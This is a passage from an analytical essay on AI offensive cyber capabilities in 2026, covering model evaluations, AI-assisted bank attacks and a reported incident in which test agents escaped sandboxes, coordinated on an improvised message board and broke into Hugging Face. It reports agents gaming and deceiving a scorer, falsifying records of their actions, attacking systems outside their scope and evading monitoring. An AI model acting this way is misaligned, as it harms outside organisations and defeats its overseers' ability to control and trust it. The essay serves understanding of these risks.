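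Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because this group had plenty of resources and had built its own system to direct Claude. The operators also had to check Claude's work, because its output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

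Many security researchers distrusted the report. It names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent comes from Anthropic's own records. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic did have an interest in advertising what Claude could do, but it also had to admit that a simple lie had got past Claude's safeguards, which was bad publicity. The criticism casts more doubt on the percentages than on whether the campaign took place.

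### A restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said showed "a leap" in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. An attacker needs both skills, the first to find flaws in software and the second to develop working methods of using them.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and offered them up to $100 million of free use to find and repair flaws in important software. Members could use the delay before a wider release to fix their programs, whereas people could do little with the extra months when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

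Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases. Four months later, OpenAI held back parts of a model's release for similar reasons.

### Finding a flaw and using it

The sceptics had better arguments than dismissing the claims as marketing, and Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), gathers most of their evidence. AISLE, a security startup, found that even some small models anyone can download could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview.

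But AISLE had already singled out the relevant code, which made the task much easier. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, five of which contain a serious flaw. A model that spots all five but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound sections will produce about 500 false alarms, so only one warning in a hundred will be real. A second model that spots all five but wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent will produce about ten false alarms, so one warning in three will be real. Both models would get the same score on a test that uses only flawed sections. Recognising a flaw also didn't show that the small models could build a working exploit.

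AISLE's result still matters for defenders. Many of them can use cheap models to search different parts of a program at the same time, and they can tolerate some false alarms if they have enough people to check them.

A second piece of evidence came from curl, a widely used code library for transferring data over the internet. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and reported four others that turned out to be false. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools had. But people had audited curl unusually heavily, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. The result is good evidence that earlier tools were already strong, but weaker evidence about the many programs that nobody has examined so closely.

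Companies with larger programs reported more success. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new class of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. That claim also covered OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show how much Mythos Preview added.

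The number of newly recorded flaws has the same problem. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The companies in Glasswing received a large budget for finding flaws at just that time. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them.

Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at discovery. It found clearer advantages in judging how serious a flaw was and in raising fewer false alarms. A model that can build exploits can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it.

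The evidence of an advance in exploit development is much stronger. Mythos Preview made large advances on two tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. ExploitGym includes flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and its testers disabled some of the protections that a real attacker would face. ExploitBench uses flaws in the same part of Chrome, but its testers left the standard protections on. Success in ExploitBench still doesn't amount to taking over a computer, since the attacker would also have to get out of the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the machine.

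### GPT-5.5 and two versions of Mythos

In late April the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already generally available (Willison, 2026), and no disaster had followed.

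The comparison suggested that Anthropic had not discovered anything its rivals lacked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thought that such abilities were increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a leap by one company is less likely, but every developer that makes its models better at programming would also make them better at attacking computers.

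Part of the similarity arose because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to testers. Glasswing members received a considerably stronger version. Several of the tests had also become too easy to show differences between the best models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, including newer and harder ones, into one index. On this index, the later version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, although Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits.

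### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

METR's time horizons show no such break. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, at "at least 16". Going from 12 to 16 hours is 0.4 of a doubling, which would take less than two months at one doubling every four months, so Mythos Preview was roughly on trend.

But the confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The model would be worse than Opus 4.6 at the lower end and 2.2 doublings ahead of it at the upper end, which would be almost nine months of progress in two months. METR's tasks are also mostly ordinary software work, and a model could improve faster at attacking software than at writing it.

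Mythos Preview did exceed the trend in AISI's time horizons, which cover only cyber tasks. AISI measures the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 its researchers estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 they had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

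It is hard to say how far the two models exceeded the earlier trend, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the tests did not show where it would begin to fail. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI did not conclude whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

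Seven months of extra progress is far too small to count as a substantial jump on AI Impacts' scale, but it could still cause harm. A company that expected to have until the end of 2026 to repair its systems would have only until May.

### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI also built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models could combine their skills into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial system.

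| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10, averaging 16 steps | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10, averaging 22 steps | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

These results help explain why people disagreed about Mythos Preview. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that the model did about as well as its rivals on AISI's easier isolated tasks and stood out on long sequences. If the steps were independent, raising the success rate on each one from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would double the number of completed attacks, from three in ten to six in ten. With only ten attempts each, though, the difference between three and six could also be due to chance. GPT-5.5 had completed two of ten attempts in AISI's first report on it.

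The ranges were also easy targets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says no defenders were watching the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

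### OpenAI rates Astra Critical

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical rating, the highest in its framework, for its next model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September.

OpenAI gave several reasons. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws in the process. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

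This is considerably more than Anthropic had shown in ExploitBench, where the sandbox still separated the attacker from the computer. But OpenAI said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across *many* well-protected systems, and its examples from this assessment cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have more evidence and good reason to keep it private, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

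Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, reported more mixed results. It gave the model 226 challenges on real software and devices, without planting any flaws.

| Predicted difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* counts 86 successes overall for Astra and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human predictions of difficulty are a poor guide to how models will perform. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular don't necessarily mean the same thing by "hardened", so this finding may not conflict with a Critical rating. If a company is unsure whether its model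 meets the threshold for a stricter rating, it is safer to choose that rating.

In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time on tasks that involved avoiding detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, even though Astra was far better at finding ways in. Against an organisation with a good security team, staying hidden may be the bottleneck.

AISI's tests of Astra also raised the concern that the model might attack without being asked to. In simulations with its cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed attacks on software outside the permitted scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra may have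 behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The result still shows that Astra can complete such an attack, including deceiving the people who maintain the software.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a *Safety overview* (2026), but initially allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced security work. It planned to give more defenders this access later. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on training the model to refuse, on automatic filters, and on closer monitoring of accounts it considered risky.

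In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The filters and account monitoring therefore matter a great deal, because they give OpenAI a chance to notice the attacker at each attempt.

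### A network without a planted way in

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In the results AISI published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

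AISI deliberately put weaknesses in The Last Ones but none in Zero Energy, which had many of the protections of a careful company, including encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. The models formed theories about how the protected systems worked, designed experiments to test those theories and built their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this in its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, far less than a team of professionals would charge.

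However, the setup made the task easier. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. They therefore did not have to break in from outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons, and the models' own safeguards were off. The simulated network had automated security software but nobody to respond to alarms, and it lacked the cloud services that most real companies depend on.

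The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the British government on computer security. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own. Many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* points out. But Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team.

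AISI builds such tests and knew how fast models had been improving, but it still forecast that this one would last much longer. A single result from a faulty setup can't show that the trend broke again, though it is a reason to leave a wide margin when planning defences.

### Attacks on banks in autumn 2026

From September 2026, newspapers and websites reported a wave of AI-run attacks on banks. Some of the reports are much better supported than others.

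The best-supported accounts come from official bodies. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, warned in November that AI-assisted attackers had abused trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. The same month, the FBI reported intrusions that used an AI-powered hacking tool called ARTEX. Two businessmen quoted in *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (Khaleej Times, 2026) say that, by the FBI's account, some of these attackers gained privileged access in under three hours.

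A claim about Latin America is less certain. Straiker, a security firm, said that criminals had used agents running on Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese model Kimi to target more than 400 financial organisations. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* stresses that the figure counts targets rather than successful break-ins, and that nobody has independently verified all of it. The agents allegedly collected passwords and got into bank accounts with little human help. When the models refused a request, the criminals reportedly used prewritten attack code. If this is accurate, the AI replaced labour much as it did in 2025, but for criminals instead of a state.

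Axios reported in October that American banks had found unauthorised AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) summarised this as banks "taking hits from AI agents". But *Is This What They Are Preparing For?* (Snyder, 2026) quotes an interview in which the Axios reporter said that in many cases customers had given an agent their password, which breaks the bank's rules but is not a cyberattack. More worryingly, she had also found evidence of agents acting in accounts without anyone's authorisation.

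Snyder writes that AI attacks on banks rose 89 per cent in 2026. He cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike, but it covers activity in 2025, and the passage he quotes concerns attackers with AI capabilities in general rather than attacks on banks.

Some of the most dramatic claims are among the least supported. Juno News' *AI cyberattacks target banks worldwide* connects ARTEX with attacks on South Korean financial institutions, some of which exposed customers' information. It also describes a China-linked group that used AI to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days and got into at least nine. It relies on unnamed reports and researchers for both claims. The second campaign would have had far more targets than the 30 of 2025, but its success rate of about one in twenty would suggest that most defences still held.

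Other incidents may have nothing to do with AI. The French bank BRED shut down its online services for two days after an attack on 1 December. Best Egg, an American lender, and two investment firms in Singapore also disclosed thefts of customer data. Khaleej Times lists all of them in an article about AI attacks without showing that the attackers used AI. The same article includes a case in which the intruders probably didn't need a frontier model. In 2023, 1,598 accounts at an Australian bank shared the password 123456, and intruders got into about 257 of them.

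In the most disruptive recent case, a late-November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cut off many of the online services that millions of benefit claimants use. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* describes the attack as AI-assisted and says that many claimants still could not get into their accounts on the fifth day. The government had not said who was responsible. Until the government explains what the AI did, outsiders can't tell whether the attackers could have succeeded without it.

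Good evidence shows that criminals and states now use AI in real attacks. But investigators have not publicly shown that any attack succeeded only because of an ability that earlier tools lacked. The substitution test is hard to apply to a crime when the victim understandably keeps the details secret.

### Hours instead of days

Officials describe the danger differently. In *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Yong (2026) calls frontier models a "game changer" because, unlike earlier generations, they can find serious flaws and carry out complex attacks by themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026) reports a warning from five intelligence agencies that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and harder to stop. Haigh agrees that the change is large but says that the tools and standards for stopping such attacks already exist and that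 only the urgency is new.

If he is right, this is close to a relabelled risk by the response test, because organisations need more of the same defences. But it may not be so simple, because he also wants them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working exploit, and a company installs the patch after 25 days. The company is exposed for five days. If AI lets attackers build the exploit in one day, the company is exposed for 24 days, and it must install the patch within six days to get back to five. Advances in exploit development do the most harm in this period between a flaw's announcement and its repair, and exploit development is also the skill with the strongest evidence of a jump.

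An office can install updates that quickly by paying for more staff or letting software do it automatically. A hospital or power station often can't, because it has to test an update first in case a fault stops essential equipment, and some old systems no longer receive updates at all. Haigh advises organisations to take systems that they can't maintain off the internet. The technology chief of the Dutch bank ING says in PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) that the bank now separates its systems from each other, even if this delays new features, and turns systems off at the first sign of trouble.

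Attackers may still lose much of their advantage over time. When a program's maintainers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safe from it, and experience with curl suggests that repeated searches can use up the flaws that current tools can find. According to businessmen quoted in Khaleej Times, Microsoft's researchers recently used AI to find 266 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which have since been repaired. Defenders who get a new model first can find and repair many flaws before anyone attacks.

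They may not have long before open models catch up. AISI found that the best open model in June 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap has not changed since June, an open model as good as Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November 2026. The NCSC expects one comparable to Astra during 2027. The developer of an open model can't withdraw it after release, or close a criminal's account as Anthropic did after the attacks of 2025.

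The argument from repaired flaws also applies better to shared software than to individual networks. One repair to Firefox protects hundreds of millions of people, but every company arranges its network differently and has to find its own mistakes. The Astra models found a way through Zero Energy even though it had no planted weakness. A company can now run this kind of test on its own network for a few hundred dollars, though it will still need people who can fix what the model finds.

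## AI agents that acted outside their instructions

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and Claude did much of the work. Some AI researchers and company leaders now make the stronger claim that an AI system can itself be a threat actor. Security specialists use that term for the person or group behind an attack, and until recently they could assume that every attack had people behind it.

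### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another. Two models took part in the attack that followed, GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. The experimental model was much more active in the attack.

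One agent improvised a message board in a shared store of software, and others found it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

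Most of the trouble began with tasks the agents could not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But some had read a paper about the test, and their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had got each answer. They spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

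Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. They think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked, since they already had the answers. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after the solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can protect answers by storing them somewhere else, but it still needs a way to judge the agents' work, and any such system could become a target. OpenAI's scorer never made the check that the agents expected, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

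The agents also organised themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the rest. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

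If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent ever used the board, so most did not behave this way. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with them, and could remove confidential material, though they say the text notes any removal important to their conclusions. Some of the counts may therefore be off. Hugging Face separately recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, so the attack itself is not in doubt.

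### Other companies and 122 test runs

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta got out of a test and reached a real organisation's systems. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company had found a fourth case by September.

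The affected organisations include governments. California's lawsuit against OpenAI mentions Australian government websites, along with the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a library of shared code. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that agents collecting data from US federal websites went beyond their tasks and found software developers' access keys on the Education Department's site.

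Nobody has a reliable count of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California alleges at least 80 incidents, 27 of which OpenAI had publicly reported when the state sued. These figures measure different things, and none is a count of successful attacks.

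In 10 of AISI's 122 test runs, according to Cross, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. That is about 8 per cent, though with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could be roughly 4 to 15 per cent. At 8 per cent, a developer that ran ten such tests would have a better than even chance of at least one unauthorised action. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), which probably describes the same tests, names the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

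Both companies had already released these models, so the problem extends beyond experimental ones. But AISI was testing security skills, and a model asked to attack one system may be more likely to attack another. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would misbehave on a routine task such as sorting invoices.

### A worm and a boat race

Programmers lost control of their software long before 2026. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm in 1988. He said he hadn't meant to damage anything, but the program repeatedly copied itself onto the same machines until they became extremely slow. By a common estimate, it affected about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet at the time.

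AI systems have also exploited flaws in their scoring for years. OpenAI recalls an agent it trained about a decade ago to play a boat-racing game. The agent got points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled the same few targets instead of finishing the race. An older experimental program for repairing software had to make its output match a reference file. It deleted the file and produced no output, which counted as a match.

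Neither unintended spread nor cheating is new by the precedent test. But the agents in the July attack also coordinated with each other and chose their target, which the earlier systems did not do. Every copy of the Morris worm followed the same instructions and spread to whatever machines it could reach. The boat-racing agent never left its game. OpenAI's agents divided up the work, shared what they found, and chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold useful files. Criminals have long coordinated thousands of hijacked computers, but a person gives the orders in those networks.

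These two features matter because they affect the defence. All copies of the Morris worm relied on the same few weaknesses, so administrators could stop it by fixing them. OpenAI tried much the same thing on 5 and 6 July, when it closed the routes that its agents had been using. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had found other routes and built a new message board.

### Poor security and learned habits

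Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, accept that AI is creating new risks but see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. By their account, the agents had learned their tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned a reward, and human hackers had used many of the same methods for decades. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, a nearly unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured sandbox, with the usual safeguards off. The writers compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits to find out how it fails.

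OpenAI's findings support much of this. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

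OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for each other and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp what the notes meant |
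| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared software store | Investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of a group of research computers | Detected unusual activity, began stopping the tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face |

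An engineer could read this table as a list of ordinary mistakes with ordinary remedies. Better communication between teams in May, or stopping the test in June, might well have prevented the attack.

The deflationary account is less convincing about the sandbox. OpenAI had tested it, but the agents got out through unknown flaws. A company can't fix a flaw it hasn't found, although it can add more barriers in case one fails. The comparison with test flights also has a weakness, because test pilots try not to endanger bystanders, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

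The agents learned these habits in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model. Developers use similar methods to train other models, so they could produce the same habits without meaning to. OpenAI's safeguards make such behaviour much rarer, but a rare failure can still happen often when a model has many users. If safeguards cut the 8 per cent rate that AISI found by a factor of 100, a million runs under similar conditions would still lead to about 800 unauthorised actions.

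The two writers also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to models that obey a harmful request and to models that disobey a harmless one. Their criticism of the word is reasonable, but the case against OpenAI's agents doesn't depend on the word. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and both companies wanted them to stop.

Less is known about how the habits formed. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to study training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine such questions after each serious incident. METR says these investigations could take weeks or months.

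### Harm without a motive

Hugging Face's staff found no sign of malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The company still lost control of servers and private data, and an intruder could disable a hospital just as thoroughly without bearing it any malice. Defenders therefore don't have to settle whether the agents had anything like a will of their own.

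The lack of a motive can make the danger harder to contain. An assassin with dynamite still had to want to kill, and most people didn't, which limited the number of attacks. The July attack on Hugging Face happened although no person wanted it. The substitution test works poorly here, because OpenAI could have hired people to break into another company but had no reason to.

Defences against human attackers usually assume that someone intended the crime. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. In the Morris worm case, a jury convicted Morris, and an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter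 the computers without permission, not that he meant to harm them. Even this lower standard is hard to apply when no person intended the intrusion.

However, courts can also apply laws that don't depend on intent. Someone who keeps a dangerous animal, for example, can be liable when it injures a neighbour. California is using laws of this general kind. But the state's new law, written specifically for frontier AI, did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

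The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent, so deterrence has to come from measures such as lawsuits against the company that runs it. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, each entity would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. The state is also requesting a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which could cost the company far more.

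Finally, defenders usually count on there being few skilled attackers. A gang that wanted 700 hackers would have to find, pay and trust them, whereas OpenAI's agents were already running, and most of those on the board joined within hours. But large numbers also have a drawback for attackers, because their contacts with each other leave evidence, as Tucker found with terrorist networks. Here, investigators could read most of what the agents had written to each other.

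Future investigators may not have accurate records to rely on, because the agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale examples in at least 96 of the transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people, but a false record could mislead people too.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in three months. After the July attack, it paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold. OpenAI restarted training on that scale at the end of August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

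A pause doesn't by itself show that a threat is qualitatively new. Aviation regulators ground a type of aircraft when they suspect a serious fault, and airlines fly it again after repairs. The response test depends more on what OpenAI had to change before it resumed. Many of the changes were familiar, such as stronger barriers between computers, less access to the internet, and clearer rules about who can stop a test. Others had no real equivalent in ordinary security. OpenAI now uses AI to monitor agents' reasoning while they work. It is also training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents, which security teams can't do with human intruders.

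The first round of changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run used a configuration error to get out of its sandbox and contact an outside chatbot. In July OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice what its agents were doing. This time, according to California's complaint, it noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. The decision to stop still depended on people, who work much more slowly than agents. OpenAI had said in August that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, staff took about four times that long.

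OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

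Outsiders have only partly checked this. In October METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review had found several more weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* adds that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. The monitoring weakness is serious because monitoring is the defence that OpenAI most regrets not having used in July.

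In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Inc. Russia mentions reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has been delayed, but says OpenAI has not confirmed that the delay is connected to the incidents. In reply to California's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that all large developers face these risks and that the state had singled it out.

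A voluntary pause also has limits, because OpenAI can stop only its own training and expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Someone running such a model at home may have no monitoring system or security team. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

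Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific prediction in September. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The forecast has already affected how people interpret ordinary faults. When computer failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible, though he was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that a router installation caused the aviation failure, a software bug caused JPMorgan's and a shortage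 of network capacity caused Microsoft's.

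## The general dispute: normal technology or new kind of danger

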